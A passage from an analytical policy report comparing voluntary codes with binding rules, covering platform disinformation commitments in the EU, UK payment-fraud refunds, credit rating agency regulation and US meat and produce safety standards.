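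Fact-checking is the clearest case of erosion because it lost the largest share of its measures, no law replaced them, and the companies that left gave little evidence that the measures didn't work.

### Whether the platforms had kept these promises

Dropping a promise changes little if the company wasn't keeping it. Mündges and Park assessed the first reports under the 2022 code, 859 pages that Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter published in early 2023. Two coders graded the response to each measure from 1 (poor) to 3 (good), and the lead authors settled disagreements. The average grade was 1.9, or 2.0 without Twitter, which got the lowest possible score.

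Many answers were incomplete or irrelevant. Asked about media literacy, Instagram described a campaign to teach young people about privacy settings and screen time. TikTok reported that fake accounts made up 0.0067% of its monthly users, while Meta's estimate for its own platforms was around 5%. Google did not separate its support for fact-checkers in the EU from its support for those worldwide, so nobody could tell how much it had spent on the commitment.

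The sections with the worst scores, research (1.6) and fact-checking (1.7), later lost 52% and 64% of their subscriptions. Ad placements, users and integrity of services all scored 1.9 and lost less. This pattern is consistent with companies dropping what an auditor was most likely to criticise. Political advertising is an exception, since it had the best score (2.2) and lost 55%, but the bans and the new regulation are enough to explain that loss.

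Platforms dropped little of the section on integrity of services, which covers fake accounts, bots and impersonation, even though their 2023 figures were missing or inadequate for 94% of the measures that required them. The count fell from 47 to 42, and Bing accounts for the entire fall. The difficulty of proving compliance therefore doesn't fully explain what companies dropped. Platforms have their own reasons to fight fake accounts, which annoy users and cheat advertisers, and most of the work happens inside the company. The fact-checking and research commitments require a company to pay outsiders or give them information, so they cost more and expose it to more criticism.

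The 2023 grades measure the quality of reporting, but a company can do good work and describe it badly. *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025), a report for the EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers called the European Digital Media Observatory, assessed eight commitments for January to June 2024. Its researchers checked the companies' claims against outside sources where they could and surveyed 91 experts. The table shows their ratings for four of the commitments and what each company did in January 2025.

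| Commitment | Google | Meta | Microsoft | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27. Independent vetting of researchers | Low, dropped | Low, dropped | Low, dropped | Partial, dropped |
| 30. Cooperation with fact-checkers | High, dropped | Partial, kept | Low, dropped | Partial, kept on condition |
| 31. Use of fact-checks in the service | High, dropped | Partial, some measures dropped | Low, dropped | Partial, some measures dropped |
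| 32. Information for fact-checkers | Low, dropped | Low, kept | Low, dropped | Partial, kept on condition |

Microsoft rated low on all eight commitments, so it had probably done little to keep the fact-checking commitments it dropped. Google's only two "high" ratings, by contrast, were for fact-checking commitments that it then abandoned, and the surveyed experts also rated its support for fact-checkers as good. Fear of a bad audit is therefore a poor explanation for Google's decision, unless it expected auditors to be much stricter than the researchers. It may have objected to the obligation itself.

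### The first audits and the 2026 reports

Auditors could not examine the code until it gained legal status in July 2025. Google's second annual audit under the DSA covered the year to the end of May 2025, so it did not include the code. The audits for 2025–26 were the first to cover it, and platforms started to publish them in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) noted in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* on 1 December that some of the year's documents were still to come, so the full set of signatories cannot yet be compared.

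Audits of the hate speech code, which started a year earlier, are the closest precedent. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) finds broad compliance with that code but uneven results on removing content. Only five of the seven large platforms that signed it included full results in their audit reports. TikTok had not yet added the commitments to its audit, and X, which did sign this code, did not report on individual commitments.

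DSA audits have generally not been very severe. In the second year, auditors gave positive opinions in 79% of cases across all platforms and obligations, and negative ones in 6%. The duty to assess and reduce risks, which is what remains once a platform drops a specific promise, received unusually many "positive with comments" opinions, which KPMG attributes to how broad and subjective the duty is. Auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on that duty for several social media companies because the Commission was still investigating them.

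Platforms both choose and pay their auditors. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, describes how X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, criticised the company on obligations that the Commission was already investigating. X then hired a different firm, BDO. In the next round, BDO gave no negative opinion on any individual obligation, although its overall opinion was still negative because of the Commission's investigations. Auditors can also be firm with a client, and FTI has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row. But there is no agreed standard method for auditing codes of conduct, so two auditors could read the same commitment differently.

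The platforms' first reports under the recognised code appeared in March 2026 and cover July to December 2025. According to the European Commission's announcement, *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), they contain data on the companies' measures and separate chapters on elections and the war in Ukraine. The companies are still reporting on their own work. Repeating the 2023 grading on these reports would show whether the prospect of an audit had improved the reporting.

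### Whether fewer commitments can be worth more

The Commission argues that the recognised code now serves as a benchmark for legal compliance and that independent auditors check compliance with it every year. Fewer promises could then do more good than a larger set that companies often ignored.

If platforms carried out half of their original 855 subscriptions, they would have to carry out 73% of the remaining 586 to do as much as before. If they carried out more than 69% of the original subscriptions, even perfect compliance with the remaining ones would not make up for the loss. Given how poor the early reports were, an overall gain is possible.

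Better compliance is much less likely to make up for the dropped subscriptions in fact-checking. Only 26 of 73 subscriptions remain, so even perfect compliance could compensate only if platforms had previously carried out less than 36% of the original 73. The ratings of Google's and Meta's work suggest that at least those two companies did better than that. The audits also can't improve compliance with fact-checking measures at Google or Microsoft, because neither company still subscribes to any.

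Some critics doubt that the remaining promises are worth the effort. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a research group that studies disinformation, wrote in July that the code risked wasting political capital and civil society resources needed to enforce the DSA. It also questioned whether any voluntary instrument can fix problems that come from the platforms' business models. The Commission has continued to recruit signatories. *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA* (Torrente, 2026) reports that the French group QuotaClimat joined in October at the Commission's invitation and is the first member to specialise in climate information. New members like QuotaClimat can help monitor the platforms, but they don't replace the measures the platforms dropped.

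Companies will also be free to withdraw from more of the code after the first audits, which will show each of them which promises are hardest to keep. Whether they do will depend largely on how the Commission treats companies that have already left parts of the code. Dropping a measure will become harder if the Commission asks Google to show that its unnamed alternatives work as well as fact-checking. If it accepts a sentence or two of explanation, companies will have little reason to stay signed up to any promise that an auditor might find them breaking.

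## Extending a code to every firm: payment fraud and credit ratings

Google and Microsoft could drop their fact-checking promises when the EU's disinformation code gained legal weight. British payment firms could not opt out in October 2024, when a mandatory scheme for refunding fraud victims replaced their voluntary code. The scheme binds firms that never signed the code, but it caps refunds, which the code did not.

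### The refund code and its replacement

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money by bank transfer, for example by advertising a car that doesn't exist or by posing as the victim's bank. British banks already had to refund most payments that a customer had not authorised, but victims of APP fraud had no comparable right because they had approved the payments themselves.

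In 2018 the Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees British payment networks, set up a group of industry and consumer representatives to write a code. It took effect in May 2019, according to the regulator's *The Contingent Reimbursement Model (CRM) Code*. The Lending Standards Board, which oversaw the code, summarises its commitments in *The Contingent Reimbursement Model Code (CRM Code)*. Signatories agreed to detect and prevent scams, stop criminals using their accounts to receive stolen money, and refund customers who were not to blame.

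The regulator later commissioned a consultancy to evaluate the change. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) reports that the code covered about 90% of relevant transactions by 2022. In 2023 signatories refunded 68% of their customers' losses and other firms refunded 17%. (The second figure leaves out TSB, a bank with its own refund guarantee. Including TSB raises it to 48%.)

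The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) explains that Parliament passed a law in 2023 requiring the regulator to make refunds compulsory. The scheme began on 7 October 2024 for Faster Payments, the network that carries most British bank transfers. The Bank of England introduced matching rules for CHAPS, which handles large same-day payments. Phoebe Seers of Reuters reports that no other country makes such refunds mandatory.

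| | Voluntary code (2019) | Mandatory scheme (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Signatories | Nearly all firms with accounts that use Faster Payments or CHAPS |
| Who pays | Generally the victim's bank | The victim's firm and the recipient's firm, half each |
| Carelessness that rules out a refund | Ignoring warnings or failing to take reasonable care | Gross negligence |
| Time to decide | 15 business days, or 35 in exceptional cases | 5 business days, or 35 if the firm needs more information |
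| Deduction from each refund | None | Up to £100 |
| Maximum refund | None | £85,000 |

The scheme gives firms fewer grounds to refuse a refund than the code did. Finextra's *Banks denying refunds to scam victims who ignore new warnings* reports an early complaint from Which? that banks were going back on their commitments under the code. A firm must now show that the customer was grossly negligent in ignoring a clear warning, reporting the scam late, withholding information or refusing to involve the police. Both sets of rules give vulnerable customers more protection than others. The law firm Foot Anstey's *The Contingent Reimbursement Model* explains that the code required banks to refund them whatever they had done. The scheme requires the same if the vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves.

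Sharing the cost was probably the most important change. A fraudster needs an account to receive the money, and under the code the firm that provided this account generally paid nothing. It now pays half, which gives it a reason to find and close such accounts.

The scheme also requires victims to claim within 13 months of the last payment, which may exclude many victims of investment fraud. Refundee, a company that represents victims, found that its clients took 18 months on average to report an investment scam. Its clients may be unusually slow to report, and the evaluation covers only the scheme's first 12 months, so nobody yet knows how many claims will come too late.

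### From £415,000 to £85,000

The code set no maximum refund, and in September 2022 the Payment Systems Regulator proposed that the new rules should not set one either. Firms objected to unlimited liability, and in December 2023 the regulator set a maximum of £415,000 (Payment Systems Regulator, 2023). This was the most that the Financial Ombudsman Service, which resolves complaints against financial firms, could then award.

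On 4 September 2024, less than five weeks before the scheme began, the regulator proposed cutting the maximum to £85,000, the amount the UK then guaranteed on bank deposits. It consulted for two weeks and announced the cut on 25 September. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024) gives the reasons for the cut. Small payment firms had warned that large claims could bankrupt them, and that this risk would discourage investment in British financial technology. For some electronic money firms, a single claim could exceed the minimum capital they had to hold. Because two firms split the cost of each claim equally, the most that one firm could owe on a claim fell from £207,500 to £42,500.

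The regulator acknowledged that it had received no new evidence on how likely these failures were, and called its decision precautionary. Of 147 respondents, 120 wanted to keep the higher figure. But 100 of them were individuals, 59 of whom seemed to be victims of the same scam, and the organisations were evenly split.

Scottish Financial News' *PSR consults on £85,000 cap for APP fraud refund limit* reports that, of more than 250,000 cases in 2023, 411 involved more than £85,000 and 18 involved more than £415,000. The 411 cases were 0.2% of the total but made up 19% of losses. Since these victims would still get the first £85,000 back, the lower maximum left out 10% of losses. On these figures, the average victim above the limit would get £85,000 back and lose slightly more than that.

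Which? argued that the cut would reward firms that had failed to protect their customers. The regulator replied that many firms had already invested in fraud controls and were unlikely to abandon them over so few cases. If the regulator was right, the threat of the higher maximum did some good even though it never took effect.

Because there were few large cases, the lower limit harms few people, but the industry as a whole could also have afforded the higher one. The difficulty was that a single large claim could fall on a very small firm. One respondent suggested different limits for firms of different sizes, but the regulator thought this would treat victims inconsistently and could not be ready in time. The regulator had learned more about how rare large losses were, but it cut the limit because of a cost to firms that it could not measure, so the cut looks more like erosion than a correction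 based on new evidence about the risk.

The limit has excluded less than the regulator expected. In the first year, more than 95% of refundable losses fell below it. Firms that had signed the code chose to refund an average of 37% of the amounts above it, although some refunded nearly everything and others nothing. A victim can ask the Ombudsman for the rest, but has to show that a firm was at fault. The limit stayed at £85,000 when the deposit guarantee rose to £120,000 in December 2025.

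### Refunds before and after

According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), victims received £316 million in the scheme's first 18 months, or 88% of the money in refundable claims. The regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports a 97% rate for claims within the scheme. Both figures exclude claims that firms judged to be outside the scheme, such as disputes over poor building work. Customers made about 438,300 claims in those 18 months, and firms accepted 301,500 as refundable.

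Frontier Economics instead compared refunds with all confirmed losses, whether or not the scheme covered them. By this measure the refund rate rose from 54% to 65%, which was worth £39 million a year to victims.

The trade association for British banks has a longer series, in UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). These are its figures for personal accounts:

| Year | Losses | Returned to victims | Share returned |
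|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £347m | £149m | 43% |
| 2021 | £506m | £233m | 46% |
| 2022 | £408m | £254m | 62% |
| 2023 | £376m | £256m | 68% |
| 2024 | £399m | £241m | 61% |
| 2025 | £501m | £320m | 64% |

Here most of the improvement came under the voluntary code, and victims got back a smaller share of their losses in 2025 than in 2023. The regulator's website shows its own figure of 88% next to the 61% for 2024. The regulator warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, and 2024 was also the worst of the three years before 2025.

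The growth of investment scams explains much of the decline in the share of losses returned since 2023. These scams rose from 26% of personal losses in 2023 to 41% in 2025, and their victims got back only about half of their money. Excluding investment scams, the share returned was 72% in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 74% in 2025. UK Finance also counts international payments, which the scheme doesn't cover.

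The clearest gains were at firms that had never signed the code. Several medium-sized and large ones raised their refund rates by 17 to 27 percentage points, and one small firm by about 45 points. These firms still refund between 21% and 45% of losses, compared with 48% to 94% at former signatories. Some of the gap comes from how firms record claims, and some from payments that the scheme leaves out, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges. Firms also judge customers differently. One rejected more than a quarter of claims because the customer had not been careful enough, while the average was 3% and some firms rejected none on those grounds.

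Customers of former signatories also lost a little in ordinary cases. These firms now deduct up to £100 from refunds in 53% of cases, compared with 93% at other firms. About 71% of APP frauds are purchase scams, with an average loss of £671, so a £100 deduction takes 15% of a typical refund.

Victims as a group still gained financially. Refundable claims total roughly £240 million a year, so if less than 5% of that is above the refund limit, the limit costs victims at most about £12 million. The £39 million gain from higher refund rates already accounts for that cost. The comparison could become less favourable as more of the large, slow investment scams are discovered.

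### Whether the scheme reduced fraud

UK Finance reports that total APP losses, including those of businesses, rose by 19% in 2025 to £576 million. Frontier Economics finds that losses were 21% lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million. Frontier Economics dates each fraud by when the victim paid, but UK Finance dates it by when the firm closed the case, so UK Finance's 2025 figure includes many frauds that began before the scheme.

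To make the comparison fair, Frontier Economics counted only losses that victims reported within six months. The fall therefore applies mainly to scams people notice quickly. It is still unknown whether investment fraud, the costliest type in the UK Finance data, has also fallen.

Losses were already falling before the scheme, by 26% on personal accounts between 2021 and 2023. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* reports that losses in the first half of 2024 were 18% lower than a year earlier. Firms had known the rules since December 2023 and may have been preparing for them. Frontier Economics assumes they were and treats the first nine months of 2024 as a transition period, so its estimate includes any fall in those months that would have happened anyway. Another law, which gave banks longer to hold suspicious payments, took effect three weeks after the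 scheme.

The scheme applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. The best evidence that it worked is the difference between firms. The five that had received the most stolen money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23% at most, and some did not cut them at all. Liability for received money was new to every firm, and it cost most where the rate was highest. One firm that had not signed the code told the evaluators that the scheme was "the main driver behind the investment" in its controls.

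The scheme probably caused a substantial part of the fall, though nobody can say how much. Some of this pattern may be chance, because firms with extreme rates in one period often move towards the average in the next, whatever the rules. But a cut of more than half at all five of the worst firms is hard to explain by chance, and it matches what the firms said in interviews.

Some of the fraud may also have moved elsewhere. Losses on international payments from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing well before the scheme.

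The scheme costs firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year in fraud prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the scheme caused all the growth in international fraud, then even with £18 million added for prevented frauds that would have taken longer to report, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. But fraud might have grown without the scheme, since AI tools have made scams more convincing.

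The scheme covers almost every payment firm but not the companies through which most scams reach their victims. UK Finance says 66% of cases start online and 17% through phone calls or texts, and it wants binding duties for technology and telecoms companies too. Banks have an obvious interest in sharing the cost of refunds, but they are right that a refund rule gives a social network no reason to remove a fake advertisement. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026), a formal consultation on changes to the scheme is due in December 2026.

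### A rating code that agencies mostly followed

Payment firms became subject to a binding rule after several years of figures on which firms were refunding fraud victims, while credit rating agencies became subject to one after a financial crisis.

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. Companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own ratings, so an agency that grades harshly may lose customers. In December 2004 IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, published a code to limit this and other conflicts of interest. The code was "comply or explain", meaning agencies could depart from it if they gave their reasons publicly.

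In 2006 the European Commission decided that the EU did not need a law on rating agencies and asked the Committee of European Securities Regulators to monitor how well the agencies followed the code. The committee's first review, published in January 2007, found that they largely complied.

Later that year the market for securities backed by American mortgages collapsed. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded. An agency could evidently follow the code closely and still give top grades to very bad investments. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described the same problem in treaties, where high compliance may only mean that the rules require little.

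IOSCO tightened its code in May 2008. A month later Charlie McCreevy, the EU commissioner for financial services, called the code a "toothless wonder". The EU adopted a binding regulation in September 2009, less than three years after the favourable review.

| Subject | IOSCO code (2004) | EU regulation (2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts and fees | No part in fee negotiations, and no pay linked to fees from companies they rate | Same rules, now binding |
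| Consulting | Keep separate from ratings | No consulting for rated companies |
| Long relationships | No rotation required | Analysts must rotate, lead analysts after four years |
| Board | No independent members required | At least a third independent |
| Large customers | Disclose the general nature of fee arrangements | Name those that provide over 5% of revenue |
| Enforcement | Public explanation of departures | Registration, supervision and penalties |
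| Payment by issuers | Allowed | Allowed |

The credit rating regulation kept the code's main rules, made several of them stricter and added new ones. It did not have to give up any content to cover more firms, because the agencies that dominated the market had already adopted the code. The payment code failed mainly because it covered too few firms, while the rating code failed mainly because its rules were too weak. Each binding rule did most to fix the weakness that the voluntary period had exposed.

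However, the regulation left the central conflict of interest in place. Analysts cannot discuss fees, but their employer still depends on fees from the companies they rate. Charging investors instead is difficult because they can use a public rating without paying. A 2013 amendment limited how long an agency could rate certain complex securities from the same source, but issuers still pay for most ratings.

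The crisis made regulation politically urgent, which explains the law's timing better than its content. Legislators already had a list of rules in the IOSCO code, whereas changing how agencies earn their money would have meant designing a new market while the old one was in trouble.

### The agencies' refusal in 2010

The United States also tightened its rules for rating agencies after the crisis, and one of the new rules failed within a day. A company has to file an offering document before it sells securities to the public. Experts who agree to be quoted in it, such as accountants, can be liable to investors if what they said was misleading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had exempted the major rating agencies from this liability since 1982.

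The Dodd-Frank Act, signed on 21 July 2010, abolished the exemption. Companies now needed an agency's written consent to include its ratings in an offering document, and the agencies refused to give it.

Companies that sold ordinary bonds could leave the ratings out. But SEC rules required ratings in the documents for public sales of many asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of loans such as car loans. Issuers could not quote a rating without consent, so new public sales of these securities stalled.

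On 22 July the SEC's staff told Ford's lending company that they would not recommend action against issuers that left the ratings out. The relief was due to end in January 2011, but the staff extended it indefinitely in November 2010. Agencies kept rating the securities and investors kept using the ratings, but the new liability applied to almost none of those ratings. In the accounting sum, Congress had made the rule much stricter but reduced its coverage to nearly zero.

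British payment firms could not respond in the same way, because avoiding the refund scheme would have meant no longer offering ordinary bank transfers. The American rule depended on rating agencies consenting to be quoted, and they lost little by refusing. The EU's 2013 amendment avoided this weakness by letting investors sue an agency that breaks the rules intentionally or through gross negligence, whether or not the agency agreed to be quoted.

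## Minimum rules, upper limits and later revision: food safety

Some food companies had voluntarily used a safety method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) since the 1970s. In 1996, the United States made it compulsory for meat and poultry plants. The rule required each plant to write its own safety plan, whereas Britain's refund scheme sets the same terms for every payment firm.

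### How a plant controls a hazard

A HACCP plan has seven parts. A plant that makes cooked burgers might complete them like this:

1. List the hazards that are reasonably likely to occur. Raw minced beef can carry *E. coli* O157:H7, a strain of bacteria that can cause kidney failure.
2. Identify the critical control points, the steps at which the plant can prevent or remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. For this strain, the main one is the oven.
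3. Set a critical limit for each point, such as 71°C at the centre of the burger.
4. Monitor it. A worker measures burgers leaving the oven every 30 minutes.
5. Decide in advance how to correct a failure. If a burger reaches only 66°C, the plant holds everything it has cooked since the last good reading, recooks or destroys it, and repairs the oven.
6. Keep records of the readings and corrections.
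7. Verify the system. The plant first confirms that its limit kills the bacteria, then regularly checks its thermometers and reviews its records.

The plant has to decide how often to monitor. If it cooks 6,000 burgers an hour and measures every 30 minutes, one bad reading puts up to 3,000 burgers in doubt. Measuring every five minutes would reduce that to 500.

Testing the finished burgers would be a poor substitute. If one burger in 1,000 carries the bacteria, testing 60 burgers gives only a 6% chance of finding a contaminated one (1 − 0.999^60), and the tests destroy all 60.

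The method works less well for raw meat because the plant doesn't cook it. A chicken plant can wash and chill carcasses to reduce bacteria, but customers have to kill the rest by cooking the meat. Plants also choose their own controls, so two plants with acceptable plans can sell chicken that differs a lot in safety.

### From astronauts' food to federal law

*The Importance of Hazard Analysis by Critical Control Point* recounts how NASA developed HACCP in the 1960s to keep food safe on space flights. Pillsbury, a food company and NASA contractor, presented the method to the food industry in 1971. In 1973, after cases of botulism, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used it as the basis for rules on canned food.

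Hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) stayed voluntary for most other foods. In 1992 an American advisory committee set out the seven HACCP principles, and in 1993 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN body that writes international food standards, adopted identical ones, but neither text was legally binding.

In 1993 undercooked burgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box killed four children and made 732 other people ill, according to the National Law Review. Washington State, where most of the victims lived, had told restaurants to cook burgers to 68°C, but the chain had kept to a federal recommendation of 60°C. The federal government then prohibited the sale of minced beef containing *E. coli* O157:H7. The Consumer Federation of America (2015) reports that the meat industry invested heavily over the next decade in reducing the bacterium.

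The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the part of the US Department of Agriculture that inspects meat, later made HACCP compulsory. Its inspectors had relied on sight, touch and smell, which can't detect bacteria. The final rule, *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996), explains that FSIS rejected a voluntary scheme because HACCP was already voluntary and most plants didn't use it. Some small businesses asked for it to stay voluntary, but the American Meat Institute, a trade association, had petitioned for a mandatory rule.

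From January 1998, the rule applied to plants with at least 500 employees. Slaughterhouses of that size accounted for 75% of production, so FSIS quickly brought most of the meat supply under the rule. The smallest plants, with less than 2% of production, had until January 2000 to comply.

Besides the plans, FSIS required written sanitation procedures, made slaughterhouses test for ordinary *E. coli* as a sign of faecal contamination, and set limits for *Salmonella*, which its own staff would check. It dropped compulsory antimicrobial treatment and standards for cooling carcasses from its 1995 proposal because it preferred to specify a result and let plants decide how to reach it. Turning the voluntary method into law therefore increased both coverage and stringency, although plants kept a lot of freedom over the details.

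### A minimum at the industry average

The result FSIS required was not very demanding. A chicken plant passed if no more than 12 of 51 carcasses tested positive for *Salmonella*. FSIS chose that number so that a plant with the average level of contamination before the rule, about 20%, would pass 80% of the time. A plant at 10% was almost certain to pass, and even one at 30% would pass about one time in five. FSIS took tougher action only after three failures in a row, which a plant at 30% had a roughly even chance of avoiding in its first three tests.

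In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that FSIS could not close a plant because of its *Salmonella* results. Ollinger and Bovay report in *Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information* that the share of chicken samples testing positive rose from less than 10% in 2000 to 14% in 2005, while contamination of beef and pork fell. About 40% of chicken plants had no more than half the positives the standard allowed, so better results were possible, but another 40% failed it.

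In 2006 FSIS warned that it would favour naming chicken plants unless 90% of them cut their positive samples to half the permitted number, and in 2008 it began publishing the names of those that had not. By 2010 only 5% of samples were positive. Ollinger and Bovay find that all chicken plants improved after the 2006 warning, and that the better ones improved further after publication began. They had no control group, because FSIS inspects nearly every plant. But chicken plants had been getting worse under the same HACCP rule before the warning, so the rule alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

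Private buyers had meanwhile set stricter requirements than the federal standard. In a survey from around 2000, about two-thirds of chicken plants had customer contracts with such requirements. The legal minimum did not prevent this, and it mattered most for plants whose customers asked for nothing more.

In 2011 FSIS lowered the limit to 5 positives in 51. It could do so because contamination had fallen. But basing a limit on past performance gives firms a reason not to improve, because the regulator may tighten the rule if the whole industry does better than required.

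### Cleaner meat and the same number of infections

Contamination fell soon after the rule took effect. The American Veterinary Medical Association reported in *Salmonella declines since HACCP implementation* (2001) that 10.2% of chickens sampled between 1998 and 2000 carried *Salmonella*, half the earlier level. The USDA warned in its first-year results that the samples did not represent all production. In *Changes in Salmonella Contamination in Meat and Poultry*, Williams, Ebel and colleagues (2020) analyzed more than 650,000 samples taken between 2000 and 2018 and found an overall decline, with large differences between products and periods, but could not identify the causes.

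It is less clear that fewer people became ill. Food Safety News' *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken* (2012) describes a USDA study that compared illness before and after the rule and estimated that the rule had prevented 190,000 cases. Ollinger and Bovay treat this as a yearly figure, which would be about 14% of the 1.4 million annual U.S. *Salmonella* infections.

Hospital records do not show such an effect. Chui, Webb and colleagues (2009), in *Geographic variations and temporal trends of Salmonella-associated hospitalization in the U.S. elderly*, examined 27,790 hospital stays of people aged 65 or over between 1991 and 2004. The hospitalization rate was falling by 4% to 5% a year before 1997 and kept falling at the same pace afterwards. Among nine regions, the trend improved significantly only in the Pacific states and worsened significantly only in one region in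 the South.

This study is weaker evidence against the rule than it first appears. Its margins of error are wide enough that it could have missed a 14% drop spread over several years. It dates the change to the start of 1997, a year before the first plants had to follow HACCP plans or meet the *Salmonella* limits. It also can't show what would have happened without the rule.

FSIS now accepts that cleaner poultry has not visibly reduced illness. Its *Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products* (2024) reports that the estimated infection rate from all sources has stayed about the same for two decades. According to WATTAgNet's *Will tougher Salmonella standards for poultry reduce human illness*, critics raised this in 2010, when chicken contamination was down by about 60%. FSIS answered that infections from other foods might have risen and hidden the benefit. Newer laboratory tests also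 detect mild infections that doctors used to miss, so serious infections may have fallen even though the total has not.

More troubling, the standard may have measured the wrong thing. It counted a carcass as positive regardless of how many bacteria it carried or whether they were a type that often makes people ill. Plants could therefore have reduced the number of positive samples without removing much of the danger. The EU's laboratory test for cars' carbon dioxide emissions had a similar flaw.

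The 2024 proposal addressed both problems. It would have prohibited the sale of raw poultry if a sample contained at least 10 *Salmonella* bacteria per gram or millilitre and included at least one of the most harmful types. FSIS expected benefits of $20.5 million a year and costs to industry of $16.4 million.

The agency withdrew the proposal in April 2025. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, mentions 7,089 comments, many of them about the agency's legal authority, the science and the burden on small producers. FSIS says it still supports the goal but needs to think further about how to reach it. The existing limits stay in place, and the notice cites no evidence that the bacteria are less dangerous than the agency had thought. In June 2026 FSIS started a voluntary pilot. The Poultry Site's *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry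 plants* (2026) reports that plants can measure *Salmonella* at several stages of processing and may ask to do less routine sampling in return.

### Water for leafy greens

Raw salad, like raw chicken, can carry harmful bacteria, but people eat salad without cooking it. In 2006, *E. coli* O157:H7 in bagged spinach from California made about 200 people ill and killed at least three. The FDA told Americans to stop eating fresh spinach, and growers unconnected to the outbreak lost sales too.

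Within months the industry wrote the California Leafy Green Products Handler Marketing Agreement, which began in 2007. Handlers, the companies that pack and ship the crop, can choose whether to join, but members must buy only from farms that follow the agreement's safety metrics, and state inspectors audit them. Companies that ship about 99% of California's leafy greens joined, so the voluntary scheme reached coverage that usually takes a law. Supermarkets wanted the agreement, and each company could see how much another company's outbreak might cost it.

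The metrics included numerical limits for irrigation water. Water that touched the leaves could contain a geometric mean of no more than 126 generic *E. coli* per 100 millilitres over five samples, and no more than 235 in any one sample. A geometric mean gives less weight to very high readings than an ordinary average does. For example, readings of 10, 50, 100, 200 and 1,000 have an ordinary average of 272 but a geometric mean of 100, so they would meet the first limit, although the reading of 1,000 would exceed the second.

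In 2013 the FDA proposed the same two limits, an average of 126 and a maximum of 235, for a federal rule on fruit and vegetables that people normally eat raw. Its final rule of 2015 kept the average but replaced the maximum with a threshold of 410 that about one sample in ten could exceed. Both versions came from federal guidelines for swimming water, which had changed in 2012. The final rule also let farms wait up to four days between watering and harvest and assume that the bacteria fell by about two-thirds each day. Four days would reduce the bacteria a hundredfold, so a farm could in theory use water with an average of 12,600.

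The federal rule was therefore looser than the industry's, but it covered many more crops and farms. However, only farms that grow sprouts ever had to carry out these tests. The FDA postponed the deadlines for other farms, then proposed a different approach in December 2021. In January 2022, it announced that it would not enforce the old requirements in the meantime (Daily Intake, *FDA finalizes ag water rule*, 2024). The FDA published the replacement in May 2024.

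| Year | California agreement | Federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Average of 126, maximum of 235 | None for produce |
| 2015 | Average of 126, maximum of 235 | Average of 126, about one sample in ten above 410, not yet in force |
| 2019 | Stricter limits in the 21 days before harvest | Tests postponed |
| 2024 | Numerical limits remain | Yearly risk assessment, no general duty to test |

Under the new rule, a farm must assess its water each year, taking into account the source, irrigation method, crop, weather and nearby land use. It can test the water to help inform the assessment. If it finds a hazard linked to animals, manure or human waste on neighbouring land, it must act quickly.

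FDA's *Standards for the Growing, Harvesting, Packing, and Holding of Produce* (2024) cites newer science and outbreak investigations as reasons for the change. The FDA expects it to protect the public better than the tests would have. Farmers had also complained that the tests were complicated. The outbreaks support part of the FDA's case. In spring 2018, romaine lettuce from around Yuma, Arizona, made 210 people ill and killed five. Investigators found the outbreak strain in an irrigation canal that runs past a large cattle feedlot, although Arizona's growers had a water-testing agreement much like California's. A monthly test has about a one in ten chance of detecting cattle waste that contaminates a canal for three days a month, but anyone who inspects the area can see the feedlot.

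The case against the change is that farms now judge their own risks and have a financial interest in finding none. A test result above 235 is hard to dispute, whereas an inspector who disagrees with a farm's assessment has to argue about the slope of a field or the distance to a herd. The FDA could also have required both approaches, since a farm can inspect its surroundings and test its water.

In 2019, California's growers started requiring farms to treat water from rivers, canals and reservoirs before spraying it on crops in the last 21 days before harvest. At least two of every three samples of this water must contain no detectable *E. coli*, and the third can contain no more than 10. The industry tightened its limits after outbreaks that the regulator had also seen, but the regulator removed the numerical limits from its own rule.

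The difference is easier to understand given whom each set of rules covers. A few large companies sell most of California's leafy greens, a high-risk crop, and another outbreak could ruin all of them. The federal rule also applies to onion and pepper growers with sales of only $25,000 a year. A test that suits the large companies may be excessive for these small growers. That is a reason to keep the tests for leafy greens, but the FDA removed them for almost every crop.

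It's too early to know whether the assessments work. According to the New Mexico Department of Agriculture, large farms had to comply from April 2025 and small ones from April 2026, and very small ones have until April 2027.

### When a standard prevents stricter rules

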